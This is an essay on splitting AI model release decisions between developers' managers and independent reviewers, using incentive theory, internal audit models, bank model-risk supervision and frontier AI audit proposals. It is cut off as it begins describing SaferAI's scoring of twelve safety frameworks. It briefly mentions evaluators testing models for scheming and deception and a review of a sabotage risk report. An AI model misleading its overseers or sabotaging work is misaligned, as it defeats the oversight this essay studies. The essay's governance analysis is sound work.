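# Dividing authority between AI developers' managers and independent reviewers

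## Who decides and who checks in an AI company

A company that develops large AI models must repeatedly judge whether a model is safe enough to train further, use internally or sell. Often the people who make that judgement also build the model or earn money from it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this a structural conflict of interest, because the company pursues capability, speed and market position while also deciding when its own systems are too risky to release. One remedy, long familiar in accounting and aviation, is to divide the authority, so that people who do not answer to the managers make part of the judgement or check it afterwards. Managers here are all those in the developer's chain of command, up to the chief executive, who are responsible for building, shipping or earning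 money from a model. Reviewers are people whose job is to check the managers' claims or decisions, whether or not they work for the company.

### The release of a model

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and must decide whether to release it. The research lead, whose team trained it, knows best how it works. The product head has customers to serve and a launch date to meet. A safety team tests the model for dangerous capabilities and tries to break its safeguards. In the simplest arrangement, the chief executive hears from all of them and decides, though a board committee may have to approve the release or may only be told about it. An outside evaluator may have had a few weeks to test the model beforehand. A regulator, where the law provides for one, may ask for documents or impose a penalty later. Which of these people can stop the release varies by developer.

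Many developers have committed to a procedure for deciding on further training or release in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual sequence. Internal teams first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold, for example whether it would substantially help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests those too, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This last step requires judgement despite the thresholds. According to the Forum, the answer depends on the deployment context and "the broader risk landscape", which leaves considerable discretion to whoever decides.

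At release the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's properties and risks. It is the main place where outsiders learn what the developer tested and who helped. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms or leave out their names, and that many omit details of method. Developers write these cards themselves, so readers who rely on them are trusting the managers' account of their own decision.

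### Proposing, approving, carrying out, monitoring

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the financial economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divided decisions in any organisation into four steps. The right-hand column below applies these steps to the release to show where a reviewer could fit in.

| Step | Fama and Jensen's definition | In the release of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation (proposing) | Generating proposals for the use of resources and structuring contracts | The research lead and product head propose a date and a set of safeguards |
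| Ratification (approving) | Choosing which proposals to implement | The chief executive or a board committee approves, delays or refuses |
| Implementation (carrying out) | Executing the ratified decisions | Product and engineering teams put the model on sale |
| Monitoring | Measuring the performance of those who decide, and implementing rewards | The board, with auditors' help, checks whether managers kept to the approved terms, and sets their pay |

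The same people usually propose decisions and carry them out, and Fama and Jensen group these two steps as *decision management*. Approving decisions and judging their results make up *decision control*. Without effective controls, managers who do not bear a major share of the financial effects of their decisions are more likely to act against the interests of the people who do. Fama and Jensen therefore expect organisations run by such managers to survive when different people handle decision management and decision control.

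The separation they have in mind allows the same person to manage some decisions and control others, so long as nobody has exclusive rights to do both for the same decision. They compare it to the bookkeeping rule that an employee who sends out the bills should have no part in receiving or recording the payments. A chief executive who both pushes for a release and gives the final approval violates this separation, unless the board has a real say.

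They also do not recommend separating the management and control of decisions everywhere. In a small organisation where one or two people hold most of the relevant knowledge, it is more efficient to let them do both, and to limit the danger by making them the main owners as well. A young laboratory run by its founders may fit this description. The case for combining the roles weakens as the company takes outside investors and the knowledge needed for a decision spreads across research, security and product teams.

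Fama and Jensen's theory needs some care when applied to safety, because they want to protect the *residual claimants*, those with a right to whatever money is left after the organisation has met its other obligations. In a large company these are the shareholders. If someone uses a model to carry out a cyberattack, much of the harm falls on people who own no shares. Paying managers in stock would ease the problem that Fama and Jensen describe, but it could make harm to outsiders more likely, since managers and investors would then share an interest in an early launch. So even a board that controls managers well on behalf of investors needs some duty or incentive to consider harm to outsiders before it can serve as a safety reviewer.

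Fama and Jensen accept that company insiders will often be the most influential directors, because insiders know the business and because the stock market and the threat of a takeover provide outside checks on managers. As Brundage and colleagues note, many of the leading AI developers were still private companies at the start of 2026. A private company has no public share price that could fall after a bad decision, and it is much harder to take over against its managers' wishes, so its board must do more of the checking.

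In the scheme, safety testing before a release supplies evidence for ratification rather than forming a separate step. The tester shares in decision control only if the person who ratifies has to heed the result. Otherwise the tester advises. The Frontier Model Forum is fairly open that its members see outside testers as advisers. It says that internal teams carry out both stages of assessment, and that outside assessments can complement internal processes and corporate governance but "do not replace" them.

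### The three lines

Internal auditors, the employees who check a company's own controls, use a different model of these roles. Their professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors, or IIA (2020), revised the model in July 2020 and dropped its older name, Three Lines of Defense, because decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities. The first line is the staff who deliver products and services to customers, and they remain responsible for managing the risk. The second line provides expertise on managing risk, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which assesses whether the whole arrangement is adequate and answers to the board. Outside reviewers are not part of any of the three lines.

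In the release example, the research lead and the product head belong to the first line, and the safety team belongs mostly to the second. The safety team can work in both because the lines are roles, not departments, and the IIA allows one team or even one person to hold roles in both. A safety researcher does first-line work when building a filter against dangerous requests and second-line work when testing a colleague's filter.

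The IIA's text gives little support to treating an AI company's safety team as the independent check, as much of the discussion of these companies does. Second-line staff contribute to management's decisions, so they are "never fully independent from management", regardless of reporting lines. A direct line from the head of safety to the board may well be worth having, and the IIA notes that the law requires such lines in some regulated financial institutions, but it does not make the safety team an auditor. Internal auditors protect their independence by making no management decisions and by declining to vouch for any activity they run or have recently run.

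Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a third line AI developers have. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a narrow range of checks, made up of outside tests of particular capabilities and safeguards, plus security certificates. It reports little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about governance, organisational controls or whether a developer complies with its own safety framework.

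### Testing a model, auditing a company, regulating an industry

An outside organisation must do more than test a model to audit the company that made it. Brundage and colleagues define an *evaluation* as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, and a *verification* as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They use *assessment* for any activity that involves either or both. An *audit* is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives others assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

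For the risk of cyberattacks, for example, a tester checks whether the model can write working attack code. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it promised, reported them fairly and waited for the results before launching. The regulator sets requirements for the company and imposes consequences if it does not meet them.

In practice, there is no sharp line between testing and auditing. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level typically takes a few weeks, and auditors accept much of what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of access through the ordinary programming interface gave no evidence that the model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, a finding that a tester could also have reported. At the second level, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence, and could report that they had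 reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels, which are designed to catch most concealment and, at the highest, determined deception, not yet achievable. They also concede that some other fields would not recognise their lowest level as an audit.

Three evaluators come up most often:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is an independent research organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
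- Apollo Research tests models for scheming and deception, that is, for a tendency to mislead the people who oversee them.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release.

These organisations sometimes do more than test. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level they define. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. This is fair evidence that outside testing can change a product, but weaker evidence about decision rights, since developers took part voluntarily and could choose what to do with the findings. Both countries also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,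 a network of governments working on evaluation methods. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes outside evaluators as "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI".

An outside evaluator's contribution depends on the job the developer gives it. The Frontier Model Forum lists confirmation as one use of outside evaluators, who re-run the developer's tests or check whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Evaluators may also apply methods of their own choosing. Developers also hire them for specialist knowledge or extra help during busy periods of testing, and an evaluator in that role is closer to a contractor working for the managers than to a check on them. Readers cannot tell which of these jobs an evaluator did if the system card only names it.

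Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to keep enough specialists and to match the pace of the technology, and that a single public auditor would concentrate power. They also consider a purely private system inadequate, and want governments to set minimum standards, accredit or supervise auditors, and punish negligent work. Their argument is reasonable, though several of them work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits.

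### Independence in form and in fact

A reviewer is independent in form when they have no tie that gives them a reason to favour one finding, such as shares in the developer, a job waiting there, or a fee that depends on the result. They are independent in fact when they can reach an unwelcome finding and state it. Outsiders can check independence in form from contracts and registers of interests. Independence in fact is harder to observe, because it depends on what the reviewer could see, how much time and skill they had, and what would have happened to them had they objected.

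Brundage and colleagues say that auditors' pay should not depend on their results. They add that this is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that a favourable report is needed to win the next contract or keep access to the models. Other fields commonly treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of an audit firm's fees. With so few leading AI developers to audit, specialist firms may find it hard to stay under such a limit.

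Company staff can see a great deal but have a stake in the result of a review, while outsiders with no such stake often see too little to judge the risk. An embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works inside the developer for a period, is an attempt to combine access with independence.

The sources disagree about internal audit. The IIA defines the role by its independence from management, which it bases on accountability to the board, unfettered access to people and data, and freedom from interference. Brundage and colleagues place internal audit, on its own, below their threshold for credible independence. The disagreement is partly about who needs to trust the audit. A board that hires its chief auditor and meets them without managers present has some grounds for trusting their reports, favorable or not. A customer or legislator has seen none of this and has to take the company's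 word.

### Incentives, conflict and accountability

Sharing a decision with a reviewer changes the incentives of everyone involved. Economists have modelled this effect formally. A research lead who expects an independent check may put more work into safeguards early on, or may instead learn what the reviewer measures and prepare the model for those measurements.

Dividing authority also brings conflict into the open. A chief executive who alone weighs a launch date against a worrying test result settles the matter privately. When a reviewer also has a say, the two may argue over what the result means, how much more testing is needed and who may read the report. This takes time and sometimes damages goodwill, but it can leave a record that others can examine.

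The effect on accountability is the least certain. The IIA insists that first-line managers remain responsible for risk however many others check their work. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help assign liability after an incident, and add that a favourable audit could help clear a company in court. If a model that passed review later does serious harm, the managers can point to the reviewer's approval, and the reviewer can answer that the managers made the decision to release it.

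## How splitting the roles changes incentives

Economists have long studied what happens when one person holds two jobs that compete for attention, and what changes when an owner gives one of those jobs to someone else. Four of their models are relevant to the release of an AI system. These models were developed to study teachers' pay, courtrooms and corporate hierarchies, so their assumptions need checking before anyone applies the models to safety.

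### When one job is easier to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) model an owner who hires a worker for several tasks. The owner cannot see effort, only noisy measures of some results, and pays a wage plus a bonus that rises with those measures. The worker dislikes risk. The worker also has limited attention, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others harder. Unusually for such models, the worker will do a moderate amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the owner asks.

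The leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and a bonus for scores draws effort away from whatever the tests miss. When the owner can measure only the first of two tasks, the best bonus rate is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how much the owner gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much more tiring effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink. If they compete fully and the product is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

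Launch dates, users and revenue are easy to count, but an attack that a safeguard prevented goes uncounted. A manager who is responsible for both sales and safety, and whose pay depends on sales, will therefore tend to neglect safety without meaning any harm. A developer could keep the jobs together and drop the sales bonus, though the manager would then put less effort into the product, or it could split the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an owner who can divide tasks freely between two identical workers should make only one worker responsible for each task and give the hard-to-measure tasks to the same worker. The worker with the measurable tasks then gets strong bonuses, and the other gets weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. Sharing a task is wasteful in this model because random errors in measuring it would affect both workers' pay, and the owner would have to compensate both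 for that risk.

A worker on fixed pay has little financial reason to concentrate on the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest limiting the worker's other activities, because a ban on competing work can partly replace a bonus. That reasoning would support a rule against safety reviewers advising the product team on the side.

The evidence cited for the theory comes from ordinary business. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of their sales after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how difficult it was to measure each salesperson's results. These patterns suggest that measurement affects how firms set pay and design jobs, but they do not show that a separate reviewer makes a product safer.

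One acknowledged difficulty is that a developer cannot always make different people responsible for quality and output. It can move the final safety test to another department, but not the care that a research lead takes over training data or the decision to look into an odd result. If the split encourages the company to raise the launch bonus, builders may take less care than before, and the reviewer will receive a worse model to test.

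### Two advocates or one neutral official

A reviewer also has to find evidence, which takes effort. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why courts and other institutions often leave this search to people who want opposite outcomes. In its model, a decision-maker can keep the status quo or move away from it in either of two directions. There may be evidence for each direction, but looking for it takes effort, and searchers are rewarded based on the decision rather than on what they found.

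Suppose an AI model is in a limited trial with selected customers, and the alternatives are to release it fully or withdraw it. A neutral official who finds strong evidence on both sides will leave the trial in place, but so will one who never looked. The owner therefore can't tell from the decision whether the official looked for evidence. Paying the official only for ending the trial creates another problem, because an official who has found good evidence for one side would lose the payment by finding equally good evidence for the other.

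A simplified version shows the cost of giving both searches to one official. Suppose each search costs K and succeeds with probability x. One search changes the decision with probability x, and two change it with probability 2x(1 − x), because two successes cancel out. The second search is worthwhile only if the official's reward for a change is at least K / [x(1 − 2x)]. If x is 0.3, that is about 8.3K, and the official expects to earn 3.5K for searches that cost 2K. Once x reaches 0.5, no reward is large enough. If each search instead goes to an advocate who is rewarded only when their own side wins, each advocate wins with probability x(1 − x). With x at 0.3, a reward of about 4.8K is enough, and the two advocates together expect to earn exactly the 2K that their searches cost.

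*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the model to contracts that also reward the information itself. It finds that people who already favour a side cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially as advocates. By this reasoning, a safety researcher known to favour caution could be a good choice to argue against a release but a poor choice to decide on it.

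The argument for having opposing advocates depends on someone else making the decision. In an AI company, the chief executive who hears from the product head and the safety team often wants the launch too, so the safety team has to persuade someone who already favors the other side. The two sides also have unequal access to evidence. An advocate who holds back damaging evidence does little harm if the opponent can find it, but the product team has the model and its records all year, while an outside reviewer may get a few weeks with the model.

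### Authority without information

Giving a cautious person the final decision does not solve this problem if that person knows too little to use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate both study a set of possible projects without knowing at first which are good. The superior becomes informed with probability E and then picks her favourite, worth B to her. If she learns nothing, the subordinate may still become informed, with probability e, and propose his own favourite. That project is worth only αB to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and rises as their interests converge. Before the cost of her own study, she can expect

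E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

The second part of the sum is the value to a superior of approving proposals she cannot judge herself. She has the right to refuse but approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. A board committee that understands one release in ten well enough to form its own view has real authority over only that one, whatever its charter provides. Overload and urgency make the problem worse. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved, and then have time only to approve it.

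More study by the superior also has drawbacks. The subordinate works less hard when she is likely to set his proposal aside, and if their interests differ widely, he may withhold information that would help her investigate. In a release decision, a well-informed reviewer could therefore discourage the research lead from looking for better safeguards or talking freely.

One detail in the paper makes the lesson less bleak for safety. An uninformed superior acts as a rubber stamp only if she prefers any serious proposal to doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the possible proposals could seriously harm her, and she can verify evidence about it, she can withhold approval until the subordinate shows that the proposal is not the harmful one. A reviewer has this leverage when their consent is necessary, but not when they must find grounds for an objection before a deadline.

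In models of monitoring, everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. Checking whether a developer ran the tests it had promised is monitoring in this sense. Choosing among untried safeguards is closer to the work that Aghion and Tirole describe, and a reviewer who takes over that choice is more likely to reduce the builders' initiative.

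The right to refuse may be fragile. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so the boss keeps formal authority and can delegate only through promises that both sides find worth keeping. A safety officer's veto rests on such a promise if the chief executive can override it or abolish the post. The chief executive is likely to be most tempted to break the promise when a release is worth most.

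### Collusion against the owner

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is honest, though sometimes idle or ignorant. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a supervisor who might make a deal with the worker he supervises. The owner cannot see whether the worker faces easy or hard conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof, which he can hide but cannot forge. A worker in easy conditions can do less for the same pay if the owner doesn't find out, and he will share that gain with a supervisor who keeps quiet.

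The owner can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor a reward for producing the proof that is at least as large as any bribe the worker could offer. The owner can also change the worker's contract so that there is less to gain from hiding it. Both remedies reduce what the owner earns, so a supervisor who might collude is worth less to the owner than an honest one, even if no collusion takes place. In an AI company, the worker corresponds to the manager, the supervisor to the reviewer, and the owner to the board or, for harms outside the company, the public. A bribe can also take the form of a promotion, a renewed contract or a friendly working relationship.

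Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal made before monitoring begins, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor. The owner can ignore this possibility if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost. That assumption is doubtful for advanced AI, where a thorough test can be expensive and still inconclusive. If a reviewer agrees to drop a difficult test from the plan, the reviewer has no bad result to hide, and an investigator who later reads the files will not find one.

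### An illustrative release decision

A small example with invented numbers shows how these forces combine. Releasing a model earns 10. If the model fails, the total loss to everyone is 100, of which the manager bears 20. Let p be the chance of failure, and suppose for now that everybody knows it.

If p is the probability of failure, the manager gains from a release when 10 − 20p is positive, so when p is below 0.5. The net gain to society is 10 − 100p, so the release should go ahead only when p is below 0.1. A reviewer whose consent is required bears 1 of the loss from delay and would suffer 50 in blame after a failure. The reviewer therefore approves only if 50p is less than 1, so when p is below 0.02.

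| Chance of failure | Right decision | Manager alone | Manager and reviewer must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Release | Release | Release |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | Release | Release | Hold back (error) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Hold back | Release (error) | Hold back |
| Above 0.5 | Hold back | Hold back | Hold back |

The split prevents the reckless releases but adds some excessive caution. Whether society gains overall depends on which models come up for review. Stopping a release with a 0.3 chance of failure saves society an expected 20, while blocking one with a 0.05 chance loses it an expected 5. If chances of failure were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the losses avoided would be 25 times the benefits forgone. But if 90 models in 100 had a 0.05 chance of failure and the other 10 had a 0.3 chance, the reviewer would prevent 200 of expected loss and block 450 of expected benefit, and the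 company would serve the public better without a reviewer.

Anyone arguing for or against a veto should therefore say how dangerous they think the typical release is. People who put most models in the lowest band will see the reviewer as harmless, while those who put many in the third row will see the reviewer as essential. Much of the opposition to vetoes makes sense only if most releases fall in the second row.

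### Pressure and traceable sign-off

The manager might not accept a refusal. At p = 0.3, the manager gains 10 − 6 = 4 from approval. By approving, the reviewer would take on 15 in expected blame and avoid 1 in delay, a net loss of 14. The manager's gain is smaller than the reviewer's loss, so the manager cannot offer enough, in money or favours, to make approval worthwhile.

Suppose that only a fifth of the blame can be traced to the reviewer, perhaps because a committee approved the release and kept no record of who said what. The reviewer's expected blame falls from 15 to 3, and the net loss from approving falls from 14 to 2. Any favour worth between 2 and 4 then leaves both the manager and the reviewer better off, while society bears an expected loss of 20.

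Reducing the reviewer's blame from 50 to 10 improves an honest reviewer's judgement but makes a corruptible one cheaper to bribe. With blame of 10 and no pressure, the reviewer would approve whenever p is below 0.1, which is exactly the right limit. But the manager can then afford to buy approval for any p up to about 0.37, compared with about 0.16 when blame is 50. Some of the bargains made at 50 would even help, because for p between 0.02 and 0.1 they undo the reviewer's excessive caution.

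This is a reason to have a named person sign off on each approval, and to record the evidence that person saw and any conditions they set. If the model later fails, blame should depend on whether the evidence at the time supported the approval. A reviewer who approves models with a failure probability of p = 0.05, on sound evidence, will still see about one in twenty fail, and if those failures ruin careers, reviewers will refuse nearly everything. The written record makes it possible to judge the approval fairly, and a reviewer under pressure can point out that others will read it.

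### How well AI development fits the assumptions

The example treats p as known, but a developer releases only a few major models a year and has little history to estimate it from. Ten releases in a row would avoid failure about 82 per cent of the time if each carried a 2 per cent risk, and still about 35 per cent of the time if each carried a 10 per cent risk. A clean record of that length can't show whether the reviewer has been too strict or too lax, and the models change between releases anyway. Infrequent releases also weaken the promises that Baker and colleagues describe, because those promises hold without outside enforcement only if both sides expect to need each other again.

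Many harms are hard to trace to a particular model, and even harder to trace to the reviewer who approved it. The victim of a fraud may never learn that the criminal used AI, or whose AI it was. When reviewers can't be blamed for a harm, only professional pride and a fixed wage remain to motivate them, and the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe arises again in the reviewer's own job. Finished tests and punctual reports are easy to count, so a reviewer may concentrate on those and think less about dangers that no existing test covers.

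Shared beliefs are a more serious problem, because the threat of blame influences reviewers only through the risk they perceive. If the manager and the reviewer both think that p is 0.01 when it is really 0.3, the reviewer in the example approves in good faith even with blame of 50, since the expected blame seems to be only 0.5. People who trained in the same laboratories and trust the same tests may well make the same mistake. Opposed advocates help here only if one of them is willing to look for evidence that both sides expect not to find. To guard against this error, a developer has to choose reviewers who use different methods and assumptions, as well as paying them separately. Even then, adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they make the same errors.

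Equity can undo the split even without a bargain between the reviewer and the manager. Suppose the reviewer owns shares that gain 4 from a release, and ignore any fall in the shares after a failure. The reviewer now gains 5 by approving, so with blame of 50 they approve when the probability of failure is below 0.1, which looks like an improvement. But with blame of 10, the limit rises to 0.5, the same as the manager's, and requiring the reviewer's approval changes nothing. A modest shareholding may therefore be tolerable when responsibility for failure is clear, but do serious harm when it is unclear.

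### The case for keeping the roles joined

Defenders of a single decision-maker can draw on the same models. Their best argument is that the people who trained a system know where it behaved strangely and which safeguards they added in a hurry. If someone else makes the decisions, the developers have to share this knowledge, and in Aghion and Tirole's model a subordinate whose interests differ from the superior's has reason to withhold some of it. Fama and Jensen accepted combining the roles in small organisations for similar reasons.

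Knowledge gained in one job may also help with the other. The formula for the best bonus allows C₁₂ to be positive or negative. If understanding a model well enough to improve it also makes it easier to secure, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding one kind of work encourages the other. Splitting the jobs would then lose that benefit. This is probably true of some work, such as tracing why a model ignores instructions, but not of the last weeks before a launch, when preparing demonstrations takes time away from testing. So a developer has reason to leave research on safeguards with the builders but give the final judgement to someone else, since the two jobs compete most for time at that stage.

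Reviewers can learn some of what the builders know by refusing consent until the builders supply evidence, but this works only for dangers the reviewers know to ask about. To find other dangers, they need direct access to the model and the people who built it, and even then they will usually know less than the builders do. These measures therefore only partly answer the objection that reviewers know less than builders, and they help less when there is less time for review.

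Delaying a release costs money, especially when rivals are about to launch or the release fixes a security flaw. In the example, holding a model back costs 10, which is worthwhile when the expected loss is 30 (p = 0.3) but not when it is 5 (p = 0.05). Starting the review during training avoids some of the delay. For urgent repairs, a company could let the manager act first and justify the decision to the reviewer afterwards, provided it defines which cases qualify before anyone has a stake in a particular launch.

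Builders may stop caring about safety once it becomes somebody else's job. Making them pay for failures might be a simpler remedy. In the example, a manager who bore all 100 of the loss would release only if the risk of failure were below 0.1, and would need no reviewer. But few managers or companies could pay for a very large disaster, and a person who cannot lose more than they own will ignore any loss beyond that.

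A reviewer can give builders more reason to make a model safer. Suppose a model has p = 0.3 and the manager is deciding how much to pay to bring the risk just below 0.1. Without a reviewer, the manager gains 4 by releasing the model as it is and would gain 8 by releasing the safer version, so the improvement is worth 4. If a reviewer will block anything above 0.1, the manager gains nothing from the unsafe version, so the same improvement is worth 8. This works only if the builders remain responsible for the safeguards and can meet the reviewer's limit. If the reviewer insists on 0.02 and the engineers cannot get below 0.05 however much they spend, the manager has little reason to pay for further safeguards and good reason to seek a different reviewer.

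## Reviewers inside the company: reporting lines and internal audit

A manager who dislikes a strict reviewer can look for another one, and this is easiest when the reviewer is an employee, because the company sets its employees' pay and decides whom to promote or dismiss. By changing which of its people hold these powers, the company can make an internal reviewer more or less independent without hiring anyone from outside.

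### Loosening the manager's hold

A safety tester might report to the research lead, who hired her, writes her yearly appraisal, proposes her bonus and can end her contract. He also chooses which of the model's abilities she tests and presents her results to the chief executive. Even if she is scrupulous, any finding that could delay the launch reaches the chief executive through a manager who wants the launch to go ahead.

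The company can take these powers away from the research lead one at a time. It might begin by moving the reviewer to a risk department whose head reports to the chief executive. The research lead then no longer appraises her, though he keeps some influence if the company asks the teams she tests what they think of her work. Her reporting line now ends with the chief executive, who probably wants the launch too.

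Changing a reviewer's reporting line won't make her independent if she still gets a bonus when a model launches. The company could reward her for the quality of her reviews instead, but somebody has to judge that quality, and the change achieves little if the judge is a manager whose model she tested.

A head of risk whom the chief executive can remove alone will think about that before each objection, even if the chief executive never uses the power. The company can make dismissal harder by requiring the board to approve the appointment, pay and removal of its most senior reviewer. Promotion is harder to deal with, because a reviewer who hopes to run a product team has reason to stay on good terms with the people who run one now. Transfers into audit also cause problems. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors recruited from technical or safety teams may audit controls they recently helped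 to design, unless the company requires a waiting period.

A manager who controls the reviewers' work plan can weaken a review without affecting anyone's career, by keeping the reviewers busy with harmless matters. The head of internal audit, called the chief audit executive, normally proposes a plan for the coming year, and the board or one of its committees approves it.

Reviewers also need to meet with the board without a manager present. A report that goes through the chief executive may arrive late or shortened, with management's response already attached. In a private meeting, directors can ask what the reviewer left out and whether anyone asked for changes.

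### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, value securities and work out how much capital they need. The staff who build or use a model often gain from a flattering result. In April 2011 two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks to separate the people who build models from the people who validate them, or check that they work as intended. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) is usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

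The guiding principle was *effective challenge*, which the supervisors defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and assumptions and bring about appropriate changes. Even an excellent critique does not meet this definition if nobody acts on it. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

The supervisors wanted validators who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. To support this separation, they told banks to base validators' pay and appraisals on the quality of their validations and on how critical and unbiased they were. They said a model's users could not do the job because users seldom challenge a result that favours them and tend to look only at the parts of a model that affect their own measured performance or pay.

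Competence covers both technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. The supervisors called the developer an important source of information, but they did not want validators to rely on the developer as an objective or sole source. An AI company's safety team could struggle to meet the competence condition, because its members may understand the model very well but know little about how a bank or a hospital will use it.

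Reviewers gain influence from explicit authority to challenge developers and take findings higher, a superior with enough standing in the bank, and the support of senior management. The supervisors suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. A director of an AI company could similarly ask for a list of the releases that the safety team delayed or altered in the past two years, and what changed each time. An empty list would justify further questions, though it would not prove that the team lacks influence, since the models may have been sound.

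SR 11-7 also called for banks to keep a model out of use, or allow it only under tight constraints, until they had fixed any significant deficiencies that validators found. Risk-control staff were to have authority to restrict a model's use. They could allow temporary use before the normal validation was complete, subject to controls such as a deadline for finishing it.

The supervisors expected to judge independence by actions and outcomes rather than by separation alone. They accepted that developers might be the best people to do some of the validation, provided an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), similarly emphasized that the signs of a good validation process are critical review by knowledgeable people and the bank's response to the problems they find.

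The supervisors wanted internal auditors to check that validations happened on time, that model owners followed the bank's policies, and that validators were objective, competent and senior enough, with the right incentives to find and report deficiencies. They did not want auditors to validate the models a second time. An auditor who had done some of the validation could not help assess the overall arrangement.

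AI developers can copy most of these rules, but their safety reviewers lack the record of past losses that bank validators can use to back-test a model, meaning to compare its forecasts with what happened. A validator whose objections rest on several years of bad forecasts is hard to ignore. A developer trying to prevent a first catastrophe has no such record. The supervisors recognised a milder version of this problem in models with little data, and asked banks to pay more attention to those models' limitations and to inform senior management fully about them.

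### The 2026 revision

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its own earlier guidance that day, including a booklet for bank examiners, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The new text keeps effective challenge, in slightly different words. The people who provide it need the expertise to conduct a critical review, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. But the agencies now say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". In the parts on validation and governance, they no longer mention validators' pay or ask banks to give control staff explicit authority to restrict a model's use.

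The agencies also made the guidance weaker and narrower. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and rapidly changing, so banks must work out their own controls for those systems. An AI developer that wants to borrow from bank supervision will find more detail about reviewers' incentives in the withdrawn text than in the current one, but neither was written for the developer's products.

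The agencies have a reasonable argument for caring less about structure, because validators can do careful or careless work whether or not they sit with the developers. But structure is easier to check than rigour. A director or supervisor can see who reports to whom from an organisation chart, but has to read and understand the reviews to judge how rigorous they are. Few directors could do that for AI models, so a rule about reporting lines and pay is probably more useful for AI models than for credit scores.

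Neither edition has figures on whether banks whose validators were more independent made fewer errors or lost less money. The supervisors relied on their own experience and what banks told them. The two documents are therefore good evidence of what experienced supervisors considered necessary, but much weaker evidence that the arrangements reduce losses.

### What twelve developers have put in writing

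Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, have checked how far developers' safety frameworks include these arrangements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, following an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues.

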